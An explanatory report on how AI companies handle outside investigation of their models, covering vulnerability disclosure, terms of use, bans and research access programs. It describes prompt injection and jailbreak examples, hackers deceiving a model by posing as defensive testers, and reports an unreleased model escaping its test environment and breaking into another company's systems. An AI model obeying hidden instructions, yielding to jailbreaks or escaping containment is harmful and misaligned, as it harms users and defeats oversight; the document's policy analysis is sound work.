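# Outside investigation of AI models: why companies resist it, why reports go unanswered, and what software vulnerability disclosure offers

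## What is vulnerability disclosure, and what counts as a flaw in an AI model?

Generative AI models are computer programs that produce text, images or code in response to a request. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build them, test them and sell access to them. An outside investigator is anyone who tests a company's model without being its employee or contractor, such as an academic, journalist, security consultant or curious customer. The investigator may discover that the model reveals private data, helps with a crime, or rates men above women. The investigator then has to decide whom to tell and when, and the company has to decide what to do with the report.

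Vulnerability disclosure is a decades-old practice in software security of telling a product's maker, and eventually the public, about a weakness that an attacker could exploit. The usual form is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the company first and publishes later, on an agreed or announced date. Many AI companies have adopted the practice for their own products. How well it suits AI products depends a good deal on the kind of flaw the investigator has found.

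### One bug, from discovery to credit

Two guides describe the steps a report normally follows. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* comes from CERT/CC, a coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University ("CVD" is coordinated vulnerability disclosure). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) with the National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British counterparts.

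Suppose a company sells billing software to online shops, and a security consultant installs a copy, logs in as a made-up customer and opens an invoice. The web address ends in 1041. When the consultant changes that to 1042, the invoice of a second test customer appears, including their home address. The program checks that the user is logged in, but not that the invoice belongs to them.

That is discovery, and the consultant is the finder. The next stage is reporting. The finder is often also the reporter, and here the consultant writes to the software company, called the vendor, with the software version, the steps taken and what appeared on the screen.

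The vendor then acknowledges the report. CISA suggests doing so within a set time, such as two to three business days, and keeping these reports out of the customer-support queue, where staff may overlook, undervalue or accidentally disclose them.

The next step is triage, the first sorting of reports by validity, severity and responsible team. Some reports, as CERT/CC observes, leave out so much that nobody can reproduce the problem, and others describe something the vendor already knows. In this case, an analyst easily reproduces the problem by repeating the consultant's steps on another copy of the software and getting the wrong customer's invoice. The flaw exposes home addresses at every shop that uses the product, so the analyst ranks it high and passes it to the developers of the invoice page. A valid but less severe report might wait, since developers seldom have time to deal with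 every report as it arrives.

The developers add the missing check. CISA recommends that they also send the fix to the reporter, who can confirm that it works, and that they look for the same mistake elsewhere. For example, if invoices lacked the check, receipts may lack it too.

The vendor and the consultant then set a date, and the vendor publishes an advisory, a public notice that describes the flaw, the affected versions, the severity and the remedy. The advisory also names the consultant, if the consultant agrees. If the vendor pays nothing, that credit is most of what the consultant gets for the work.

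Finally, the shops, which CERT/CC calls deployers, have to install the new version. Until they do, their customers remain exposed, and attackers can now read about the flaw in the advisory. This is a large part of the reason for holding back the advisory until a fix exists. A company that runs its software on its own servers is both vendor and deployer, and can fix the flaw for everyone at once. AI companies are in that position with any model that customers reach only over the internet.

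Everyone involved keeps the flaw secret between the report and the advisory, a period called an embargo. CISA warns that a longer embargo is not always safer, because attackers may find the flaw independently and each additional person who knows about it can leak it.

### Policies, bounties, catalogs and coordinators

A **disclosure policy** is a company's published set of rules for testing its systems and reporting flaws. CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* orders US federal agencies to publish such policies, which should tell the public where to send a report, which kinds of testing the organization authorizes on which systems, and what communication to expect. A program's scope is the list of products and kinds of flaw it accepts. CISA wants scope to be as wide as possible because attackers ignore such boundaries, but it still wants testers forbidden to plant malware, delete data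 or knock a service offline. It also wants policies to include a safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against testers who follow the rules in good faith.

A **bug bounty** is a program that pays for valid reports. Some companies run their own, and others hire a platform such as HackerOne. Earlier research summarized in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) found that bounties bring in more reports, often for less money than a company would spend finding the same vulnerabilities itself. OpenAI has a bug bounty, and its short disclosure page refers people who find vulnerabilities to that program for the detailed rules.

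Many researchers never report a vulnerability because they cannot find out whom to tell, according to Foudil and Shafranovich's *A File Format to Aid in Security Vulnerability Disclosure* (2022). This specification defines **security.txt**, a small text file that an organization puts in a fixed place on its website so that people and programs know where to look. The file must contain a contact and an expiry date. It can also link to the organization's disclosure policy, an encryption key, or a page thanking earlier reporters.

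**CVE**, short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, is a catalog of publicly disclosed cybersecurity vulnerabilities, with one record for each, according to the CVE Program's *About CVE* page. The billing hole would get a single number, which the vendor, the shops and the makers of scanning tools could all use to be sure they meant the same hole. Organizations authorized by the program, many of them vendors, assign the numbers. The count for 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, according to Abdullahi (2026) in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*.

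**Coordinators** help when the person reporting a flaw and the vendor cannot manage alone, for example because the vendor does not answer or because the flaw affects many companies' products. CERT/CC is the oldest well-known coordinator, and CISA does similar work. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC decides whether to accept a case based on the problem's scope and severity and on whether the center has anything to add. If it accepts, its staff try to reach the vendor, help test a fix if the vendor wants help, and plan a public notice.

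### How the practice came about

In the early years of computer networks, people who found a security hole usually told the vendor quietly and hoped for a fix, according to a 2001 history on the mailing list Information Security News. After CERT began work in 1988, its staff checked reports, alerted vendors, and published the details once a fix was available.

In the 2007 essay *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier argued that software vendors had little motive to fix flaws in their products because the flaws hurt customers far more than they hurt the vendors. Companies therefore ignored reports, and some threatened researchers with legal action if they went public. Publishing a flaw gave the vendor a reason to fix it by creating a public-relations problem.

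Researchers who had lost patience turned to full disclosure, which means publishing the details of a flaw before a fix exists. Their main forum was Bugtraq, an open mailing list that started in 1993. In *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?*, Jeremy Rauch (1999) gave two reasons for distrusting private reporting. First, attackers sometimes have a working exploit months or years before an honest reporter finds the flaw. Second, exploits had repeatedly surfaced while vendors were still preparing their patches. In either case, secrecy leaves customers exposed and uninformed.

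Microsoft's Scott Culp (2001) replied angrily in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*. He wrote that five computer worms had just caused billions of dollars of damage, and that the security community had helped the people who made them by publishing what amounted to blueprints.

Both men had an interest in the outcome, since Rauch was a founder of the company that ran Bugtraq and Culp was writing for the vendor of much of the software under attack. Their factual dispute was also hard to settle, as Rauch conceded, because nobody can observe what would have happened if a published hole had stayed secret. But the two camps were closer in practice than in their rhetoric, because Bugtraq encouraged its members to notify the vendor before posting.

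Coordinated disclosure with a deadline is a compromise that gives the vendor time to fix a flaw but doesn't let it keep the flaw secret indefinitely by doing nothing. When a vendor is reluctant, the threat of publication provides much of the pressure to act. CERT/CC publishes 45 days after the first report whether or not a patch exists, though it will publish sooner if attackers are already exploiting the flaw and later if the fix requires changing a technical standard. Its staff consider 45 days already tough for a large organization. They also think that if no responsible body published, frustrated finders would do so themselves to force the vendor to act.

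### Five kinds of flaw in generative AI

A flaw, in the broadest sense, is any unwanted property of an AI system. Some flaws are security vulnerabilities, which let someone break a system's confidentiality (by reading what should be secret), integrity (by altering what should not be changed) or availability (by stopping the service from running). Others are behavioral flaws in what a model says or does, such as bias, deception or harmful advice. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, March 2024) cites published research on privacy leaks, bias and a wide range of jailbreaks in generative AI.

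An AI product can have a *conventional security hole*. For example, a chatbot company might store each conversation at a web address ending in a number, so that anyone who changes the number sees somebody else's conversation. This is the same kind of flaw as the billing bug, and it doesn't involve the model.

In *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, and the model follows them against its user's interest. For example, a woman asks her AI assistant to summarize her email. One message contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward her bank statements to a stranger, and the assistant follows it.

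A *jailbreak* is an input that makes a model produce what its safeguards are meant to refuse. For example, a model may refuse to explain how to make a poison, then explain it when the user presents the question as a scene in a novel. Unlike prompt injection, where the user is the victim, a jailbreak is the user's own attempt to get around the rules.

Companies train models on enormous collections of text, and a model can leak this training data by repeating pieces of it word for word. For example, if someone types the first line of an old web page, the model might continue with a private person's name and telephone number.

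Bias is one kind of flaw. For example, an employer uses a model to score job applications, and an investigator submits the same résumés many times, half the time under men's names and half under women's. The résumés with women's names score lower on average.

The chatbot company can handle the first of these through the software process unchanged. The reporter can demonstrate the flaw with one test, which someone else can repeat in a minute. A developer can then write the missing check, and the reporter can confirm that the fix works. Nobody needs to debate whether this is a flaw, because strangers clearly shouldn't be able to read each other's conversations.

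Bias in a model that scores résumés fits poorly into the software vulnerability disclosure process almost from the first step. An analyst can't confirm it by testing one résumé, because the flaw is a difference between averages over many answers. The report probably arrives at a security address, where staff sort reports by what an attacker could do, but this flaw involves no attacker. The employer is using the product as intended, and the people harmed are applicants who may never learn that a model scored them. The vendor and investigator may also disagree about how large a gap is too large, or which groups to compare. There is no missing line of code to add, since the model learned the pattern from its training data. Finally, the CVE catalog has no natural place for the flaw, because it covers cybersecurity vulnerabilities.

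The other three fall somewhere in between, and specialists disagree about where. Piao and colleagues describe two schools of thought. The first holds that AI vulnerabilities are a separate category because they exploit rules that a model inferred from data instead of instructions that a programmer wrote, so companies need new disclosure rules for them. The second holds that only the outcome matters, so a command that makes either a database or a language model leak confidential data exploits a vulnerability.

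The outcome test works well for the stolen bank statements and mostly works for the leaked telephone number. Jailbreaks are harder to classify, because a poison recipe may break the company's own rules without exposing anyone's data or damaging any system. Bias doesn't count as a flaw under this test, however much harm it does. A company that borrows its definition of a flaw from software security therefore excludes some flaws from the start. In practice, companies define flaws quite differently.

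### Good-faith research

This borrowing from software security also affects who counts as a legitimate investigator. In 2022 the US Department of Justice directed federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the main American anti-hacking law for good-faith security research, which it defined as accessing a computer solely for "good-faith testing, investigation, and/or correction of a security flaw or vulnerability." The researcher must work in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public, and must use the results primarily to make that class of devices or services, or the people who use them, safer. Finding a flaw in order to extort money from the owner does not qualify, even if the finder calls it research. The policy is guidance on when to prosecute, which is narrower than legal protection.

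The consultant with the billing software clearly meets the definition. The investigator with the résumés is just as careful and well-meaning, but it is doubtful that a gap in average scores is a "security flaw." Longpre and colleagues therefore broadened the idea to cover attempts to draw out any unwanted behavior that a company's usage rules normally forbid. HackerOne similarly offers companies on its platform a safe harbor for AI research, separate from its older one for research on conventional systems. The AI safe harbor covers tests of model behavior, unintended outputs and ways around safeguards. Companies have to opt in to it, while new programs get the older one by default.

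## How do AI companies limit outside investigation of their models?

The consultant in the billing example installed the software on a private machine, where the vendor couldn't watch or stop the tests. Customers reach most leading AI models only over the internet, so the investigator with the résumés needs an account. Longpre and colleagues point out that this gives AI companies more control than search engines have, since anyone can search without an account, and more than social networks have, since many posts there are public. An AI company can set conditions on the account, close it, limit its requests, hide how the model works, and give better access to people it chooses.

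### What researchers reported in 2024

Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven developers in March 2024: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Inflection, Cohere and the image generator Midjourney. Only Meta and OpenAI gave outsiders more than finished answers. Meta let people download its Llama 2 model, and OpenAI revealed the scores its model gave to the five most likely next words. OpenAI, Google and Meta ran bug bounties for security holes. Anthropic and Meta had safe harbors for security research only, and both reserved the sole right to decide who was acting in good faith. OpenAI's safe harbor also covered academic safety research, but the company had added that only in January, after reading a draft of the paper. Cohere allowed deliberate stress testing if testers reported harmful results, though it made no legal promise. Four of the seven had no process for users to appeal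 the loss of an account.

"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" reports known cases of OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspending accounts during public-interest research, most of them at Midjourney. The paper withholds most of the details to keep the researchers anonymous, but it describes an investigation by Gary Marcus and the artist Reid Southen, who found that Midjourney had what they called a "visual plagiarism problem." Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars, and it blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made opening a new account difficult. It also added a warning to its terms for users who knowingly infringe copyright and cost the company money: "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You."

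Some researchers applied to companies' access programs and never heard back, partly because the companies had assigned few people to read applications. The authors had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped. Uncertainty also led some researchers to test milder attacks than they otherwise might have, or to work on text instead of images. Some showed their results only to close contacts.

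This is weaker evidence than a systematic survey would provide. The policy comparison rests on public documents, but the accounts of researchers' experiences come from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues. The authors acknowledge that this sample leaves out people who lacked access or whom legal uncertainty had deterred entirely, which could make the deterrent look smaller than it was. On the other hand, the authors were arguing for legal protection for their own kind of work, and Southen was one of them. They also described OpenAI's enforcement as often lax. Their evidence shows that four companies suspended researchers, but it includes no count of the suspensions or of the researchers who tested the same models undisturbed.

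### What the terms forbid now

Most large developers still forbid jailbreaking, but their rules differ considerably in what else they cover and how an investigator can get permission.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards," but do not define safety testing. In a separate passage about training rival models, OpenAI permits "model evaluation and benchmarking." The résumé test is probably evaluation, and the poison recipe disguised as a scene in a novel clearly circumvents a safeguard. Testing whether the model lies to its users could count as permitted evaluation or as a prohibited activity. OpenAI may make exceptions for "specific partners" case by case, each covering only the approved partner and use.

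Anthropic's rules are clearer. Its *Usage Policy* bars jailbreaking and prompt injection "without prior authorization from Anthropic." The current version took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API usage policy*. The résumé test needs neither technique, and Anthropic gives an email address for reports of biased or harmful answers. The policy's rules on breaking into computer systems exempt security research that the system's owner has authorized or that falls within a bug bounty's scope, but the jailbreaking rule makes an exception only for users with Anthropic's prior authorization.

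SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, makes the chatbot Grok. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) forbids "jailbreaking, adversarial prompting, or prompt injection." Only members of an official red team, a group authorized to attack a system to find its weaknesses, and people with the company's written consent may circumvent its safeguards. xAI's January 2025 version of the policy required only the company's "official blessing." An undated xAI enterprise agreement goes further and forbids customers to use tools that "benchmark" the service. On its face, this would rule out the résumé test too. People who use Grok through the social network X come under X's own terms. A new clause in the 2026 terms counts jailbreaking as misuse, as CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone* notes.

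*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compares the terms that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI had in force in November 2025. Google had a general policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, terms for programmers using its Gemini models, and wider terms for programmers using any Google service. The researchers found it difficult to tell which applied to what. DeepSeek, the only Chinese company in the comparison, had a short and fairly unspecific list of prohibitions, and named Hangzhou as the place for settling disputes. All five companies had some rule against abusing the platform, and these rules often covered breaching safeguards. The researchers conclude that the terms would prohibit research into how easily users can get past those safeguards, however important that research is.

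Vague terms probably give investigators more freedom in practice, but they also make it hard to know in advance what could make someone lose their account. The uncertainty affects more than jailbreaking. For example, Anthropic restricts systems that infer people's emotions, and OpenAI requires approval for national-security uses. Security researchers with military funding may therefore need OpenAI's approval, but Davidson and colleagues found no link for requesting it.

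Meta was unusual in 2024 because researchers could run Llama 2 on their own computers, so Meta couldn't stop them by suspending their accounts. But they had to accept a license to download the model, and Meta reserved the right to terminate that license if someone used the model's output in intellectual-property litigation.

A ban in a company's terms doesn't always stop outsiders from testing its models. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that in July 2026 researchers at the firm Mindgard showed that a jailbreak already known to work on ChatGPT also worked on Grok. A simple prompt produced images of nude women and bloody body parts without explicitly asking for them. Mindgard took the finding to a news outlet. A doctoral student whose thesis depends on one account may be less willing to risk losing it than a firm that tests AI models for a living.

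### Closing an account

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says the company looks for violations with automated systems, including classifiers (programs trained to sort content into categories), and then assesses the accounts they flag. The conduct it may prohibit includes attempts to get around its safeguards. This is a problem for good-faith research because an investigator and a criminal can use the same jailbreak, word for word. They differ in what they do with the answer, which the conversation may not show.

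OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* tells researchers who think their work got them banned that the company supports responsible safety research but that its usage rules still bind them, and it directs them to an appeal form. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) allow the company to suspend a user at its sole discretion, without notice or a refund, though the user can appeal by email. Anthropic may warn, slow down, suspend or cut off anyone it suspects of a violation.

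Two suspensions from 2026 give some idea of the process, although neither customer was testing safety. *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, a post that summarizes press reports, describes an Argentine startup, Belo, that lost more than 60 accounts after what it called a vague notice. Belo could appeal only through an online form, and Anthropic restored access after about 15 hours. Anthropic also suspended the software developer Peter Steinberger, then reinstated his account within hours, after the case had attracted public attention that an unknown researcher couldn't count on. The appeal form is an improvement on 2024, when Longpre and colleagues found no appeals process at Anthropic.

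### Rationing requests and hiding the model's workings

Measuring bias takes many runs. Suppose a model's score for the same résumé varies from one run to the next with a standard deviation of ten points, and a woman's name lowers the score by two points on average. The investigator needs roughly 400 runs with men's names and 400 with women's to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. Repeating the test for forty occupations takes 32,000 runs.

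Studying bias takes more prompts than anyone will type by hand, but OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover the consumer version of ChatGPT, forbid users to extract answers automatically or get around rate limits. Investigators have to pay for the API, the interface through which other programs send requests to a model, and accept separate business terms. OpenAI limits the rate of requests there too, but customers can ask for a higher limit. SpaceXSI forbids unauthorized bots and scripts. These restrictions also help companies manage demand and prevent abuse, so they aren't in themselves a sign of hostility to research. They still make bias much harder to study, while they have far less effect on someone who can demonstrate a jailbreak with one prompt.

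Better access to the model's workings would make many of those runs unnecessary. A language model writes by scoring every possible next word and choosing among the most likely. In a simple case, an investigator who could see all the scores could read the chance of each résumé rating from one request instead of estimating it from 400. Researchers also want access to the model as it was before safety training, to see what the training changed, and to a version that stays the same while they study it. Longpre and colleagues add that when a request to a closed system fails, an outsider often can't tell whether a filter caught the question, the model declined to answer, or the website cut the answer off.

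Downloadable models largely solve this problem, which helps explain why so much of the research in 2024 used Llama 2. But investigators also want to test the products that millions of people use, and companies typically keep those closed. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and someone checking for deception would want to compare those steps with the answer. OpenAI now forbids users to extract "protected reasoning" by circumventing safeguards.

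### Programs that researchers can apply to

OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program* offers up to $1,000 in API credit. The suggested topics include fairness, misuse and methods of red teaming, and OpenAI is especially interested in applicants with little money or institutional support. The credit is useful for a bias study, but it works only on models that are already public, and the usage policies still apply. OpenAI therefore funds research on misuse without clearly permitting researchers to attempt misuse. An accepted proposal may count as "solicited" safety testing, but OpenAI doesn't make this clear in its description of the program.

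The application process is also slow. OpenAI reviews applications in March, June, September and December, and successful applicants receive the money four to six weeks later, according to its FAQ. Someone who notices a worrying pattern in early April could have to wait until July or August to begin investigating it. The FAQ also says that every applicant will get an email after the review, which addresses one of the complaints from 2024.

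OpenAI has also widened access by offering academics a free year of its advanced models. According to the University of Oklahoma's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, more than 13,000 applications represented up to 65,000 researchers, and OpenAI planned to choose the first 10,000 by lottery. Most of this access is for people who want to use AI in their own science, such as chemists, rather than investigate the models. OpenAI's safety fellowship comes closer to supporting outside investigation. OpenAI gives outside fellows a stipend, computing support and mentors, and expects a substantial piece of research in return, but it does not give them access to its internal systems.

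### When the model refuses to help

Security researchers who want to use AI models to find holes in other software have a different problem, because the models' safeguards often block their requests. Antipov (2026), in *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей*, a Russian news report on the industry's complaints, explains that a suspected hole may be unreachable in practice or depend on a rare configuration. Chris Anley of the security firm NCC Group says it is hard to confirm the danger without trying to exploit the hole. But a working exploit would be just as useful to a criminal.

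The refusals can hinder the investigation of a real attack. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty*. Hugging Face's staff turned to commercial models to help investigate, but the models could not distinguish the forensic work from an attack, Forkast reported. The team switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own machines.

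Anthropic and OpenAI have responded with verification programs, which loosen the safeguards for people who prove who they are and what they do. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has had three tiers since October:

- **Defense Access** covers work such as analyzing malware and confirming vulnerabilities. It is open to individuals, including independent researchers and bug bounty hunters, who show photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide in two days.
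- **Red Team Access** covers developing exploits and attacking systems with their owners' permission. Only organizations can apply, for up to 75 users. The target is two weeks, but high demand has made reviews slower.
- **Specialized Access** is for organizations that test critical systems such as power grids. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government, sets no target date and allows up to 25 users.

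The consultant from the billing example could probably join the first tier within days. To join the second, the consultant would have to apply as a firm and provide evidence such as a recent CVE credit in the firm's name. A small firm without such evidence needs at least two testers with recognized certificates, so a one-person business could easily fail to qualify.

Anthropic warns approved members that permitted work may still be blocked. Specialists told reporters that the same request could get a full answer one day and a refusal the next, according to Antipov. Anthropic also normally requires members to let it retain their data, a serious drawback for anyone with an unpublished vulnerability, which can be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Paolo Stagno of Crowdfense told reporters that the company prefers to keep such work on local models. The complaints are anecdotes without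 a measured refusal rate, and they come largely from people who sell security services and would benefit from looser rules. But Anthropic's own warning supports the claim that approved members still face refusals.

These programs help investigators of AI models less than they seem to. An organization with Red Team Access may use Claude, Anthropic's model, to attack its own billing software, but needs separate approval to do this for clients. The usage policy still applies in full, so membership alone does not authorize its testers to jailbreak Claude.

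### Testing by invitation

Companies pay outsiders to jailbreak their models, usually in private. OpenAI made its *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) permanent in July and doubled the top reward to $50,000. To win it, a tester must find a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats an entire preset challenge on biological dangers. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* covers more than conventional security flaws but leaves most jailbreaks to occasional private campaigns, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward*.

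This is more than most outsiders could get in 2024, and $50,000 is a good reason to take part. But testers give up control over publication. Unlike coordinated disclosure, a non-disclosure agreement may have no end date, so a tester who signs one may be unable to warn the public if the company is slow to act.

Institutions can sometimes get more access. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives selected institutions more detailed answers on subjects that could be used for either medicine or weapons, but only institutions with a service agreement with the company can apply. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* list the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and the nonprofit METR among the organizations that have evaluated its models.

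## Why do some companies resist outside investigation?

AI companies say they have to stop criminals and keep rivals from copying their work, and a stranger who sends thousands of odd requests could be either. They seldom say they don't want outsiders to test their models. Critics suspect that companies also fear lawsuits and bad headlines but have little reason to admit it. Any of these motives could lead to the same clause in a usage policy, so the policies are poor evidence of why companies wrote them.

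### Telling testers from attackers

Companies say they have trouble distinguishing good-faith testers from attackers. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI gives the example of someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code." That person may be about to repair the code or attack a system that runs it. OpenAI acknowledges that restrictions meant to prevent harm have also caused trouble for people doing good-faith work.

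Asking users about their purpose doesn't help much, because attackers lie. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool to break into a few organizations. According to Anthropic, the hackers split the work into small, innocent-looking tasks and told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security firm and was doing defensive testing.

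The number of cases makes careful judgment harder still. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day. It received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. Those figures cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries, and don't show how many of the users were researchers. But no company could have staff investigate the motives behind 63,000 accounts a day, and the successful appeals suggest a fair number of bans are mistakes.

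Anthropic sometimes acts on suspicious behavior without knowing the user's intent. The Tom's Guide article *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes biologists who got around geographic restrictions and took steps to hide the purpose of their work. Anthropic cut off their access, although it didn't know whether they were trying to develop a pathogen.

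Longpre and colleagues accept that the problem is real but think companies can solve it. They propose a legal safe harbor that would judge investigators afterward by their conduct. For example, someone who exposed private data or published a dangerous exploit too early would lose the protection. Judging conduct afterward works for a lawsuit, which comes months after the test, but not for the decision to close an account, which the company has to make while the suspicious requests are still arriving.

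The same researchers want universities or nonprofits to vet people for accounts in advance. Each institution would get its own API keys, so the company could trace any misuse to that institution and hold it responsible. Meta has shared social media data in a similar way, with the University of Michigan as the intermediary. The researchers acknowledge that, under their proposal, a company could pick only a few partners and leave out its critics.

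OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that the company doesn't expect the identity checks in its verification program for security work to prevent all misuse. If OpenAI can accept that risk from people who use its models to attack software, it could presumably accept a similar risk from people who test the models' own safeguards. The difficulty of telling researchers from malicious users is a good reason to be cautious about anonymous users, but a much weaker reason to restrict a university laboratory that gives its name.

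### Helping criminals by publishing attacks

Publishing a jailbreak can give it to people who could never have found it themselves. Microsoft's Scott Culp made this complaint about software exploits in 2001, and the non-disclosure agreement for OpenAI's biology bounty is consistent with that worry.

Anthropic used a related argument in June 2026 to explain why it had hidden one of its safeguards. It said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and that takes time (reproduced in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the new model quietly gave weaker answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development. Anthropic had disclosed this in one paragraph of a 319-page safety document, and estimated that it would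 affect about 0.03% of traffic. After a day of protests from researchers, the company agreed to make the safeguard visible.

Outsiders can't evaluate a safeguard if they don't know when it is operating. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, critics worried that academics couldn't benchmark the model. An investigator might have measured how well Fable 5 helped with AI research and unknowingly published a score for the version weakened by the safeguard.

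In the same week, researchers at Amazon used a series of prompts to get around some of Fable 5's other safeguards and obtain information about cyberattacks that the model was supposed to withhold. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* collects the press accounts. Amazon raised the matter with senior US officials on a Thursday, and by Friday evening the Commerce Department had imposed export controls. Anthropic withdrew the model, which stayed offline until July 1. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reportedly argued that the jailbreak was narrow and left most of the safeguards intact.

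It is unclear how dangerous the jailbreak was. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) cites people familiar with Amazon's concerns, who said that it let Fable 5 write proofs of concept. These show that a vulnerability is real, and security teams often use them to understand and fix it. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, saw a copy of the findings and said that the prompts were designed to support defensive work. US officials reportedly suspected that a group linked to China had already used the same method, but the basis for that suspicion is unknown and Anthropic disputed it. If the officials were right, keeping the jailbreak secret from the public did not stop attackers from using it.

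Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, make a general version of this reply. They argue that foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway, and that without widespread testing nobody else will know the flaws exist. They go too far in saying that safety testing adds no risk. A foreign intelligence agency may not need a published prompt, but a less capable criminal can copy one in seconds. But most of that danger comes from publishing working details too early, and a company can reduce it by asking investigators to wait, so the danger is little reason to forbid the test itself. Waiting is harder to arrange if the company can't fully repair the flaw, because there is then no obvious date when publication becomes safe.

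### Copying a model by asking it questions

**Distillation** means training one AI model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies routinely distill their own large models to make smaller, cheaper ones. A rival can distill a company's model without permission by sending it many questions and training on the answers, which costs far less than developing the same abilities independently.

Companies and the US government both give fear of copying as a reason for watching heavy users. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic says it responded by strengthening verification for educational accounts, startups and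 "security research programs," because people often used these routes to set up fraudulent accounts. This is direct evidence that fear of copying has made access harder for at least some researchers.

An honest investigation can look much like distillation. The résumé test for forty occupations took 32,000 runs, about a fifth of the traffic that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek. Anthropic looks for signs such as huge volume in a few areas and highly repetitive prompts, and the résumé test has both. Someone studying deception would also want the model to write out its reasoning, which is what DeepSeek allegedly asked Claude to do to collect training data. The résumé test differs from distillation mainly in its content, since thousands of ratings of near-identical job applications would be of little use for training a rival model.

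In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, an advisory that names the same three developers along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies urge American companies to watch for new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage, and for individual subscriptions with the traffic of a large business. They also recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the suggested methods include limiting how deeply the model reasons and moving suspects to a weaker model without telling them.

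These methods could ruin the résumé study if a company wrongly flagged the investigator. If the company silently switched the account to a weaker model halfway through the test, and that model rated women's résumés lower, the investigator might report a bias that the advertised model doesn't have, or miss one that it does. With an outright ban, the investigator would at least know that something had gone wrong. However, the advisory only makes recommendations and doesn't show that any company has treated a researcher this way. It also can't explain Anthropic's stricter checks on research programs, which came more than six months earlier.

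China's embassy in Washington rejected the whole complaint, calling it a deliberate attack on the country's progress in AI, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. Anthropic also has a policy interest in the matter, because it uses the campaigns to argue for tighter export controls on advanced chips. But the claim that copying happens on a large scale seems well supported. Anthropic describes specific evidence, such as payment methods shared between accounts and technical data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and the three agencies reached a similar conclusion.

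It is less clear whether such copying justifies broad limits on research, because Anthropic says it looked different from normal use. In Reuters' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, from October, Anthropic reports that distillers extract 90% to 99% less reasoning under new safeguards, which have a false positive rate below 0.1%. A company that can identify copying this accurately has less need to restrict everyone who sends a lot of requests.

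The error rate among researchers could be high even if the overall rate is low. If one legitimate user in 10,000 runs large experiments, and the system wrongly flags all of these users, they would add only 0.01 percentage points to the false positive rate, and the total could still be below 0.1%. To find out how the safeguards affect research, Anthropic would have to measure the error rate among researchers separately.

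### Leaving a record for regulators and courts

Suppose the résumé investigator emails the results to the company in March, and nobody acts on them. In September a rejected applicant sues. The email shows that the company had known about the bias for six months, which it could otherwise have denied. A lawyer might therefore prefer that the company never receive such emails.

The claim that companies have this motive comes mostly from critics. Longpre and colleagues list lawsuits among the things a company can avoid by limiting researchers' access. Klyman and colleagues report that some companies support a safe harbor but that many legal teams are averse to risk. They also report that several companies have said they won't change their policies until the government makes them. They don't name the companies, so nobody else can check these reports.

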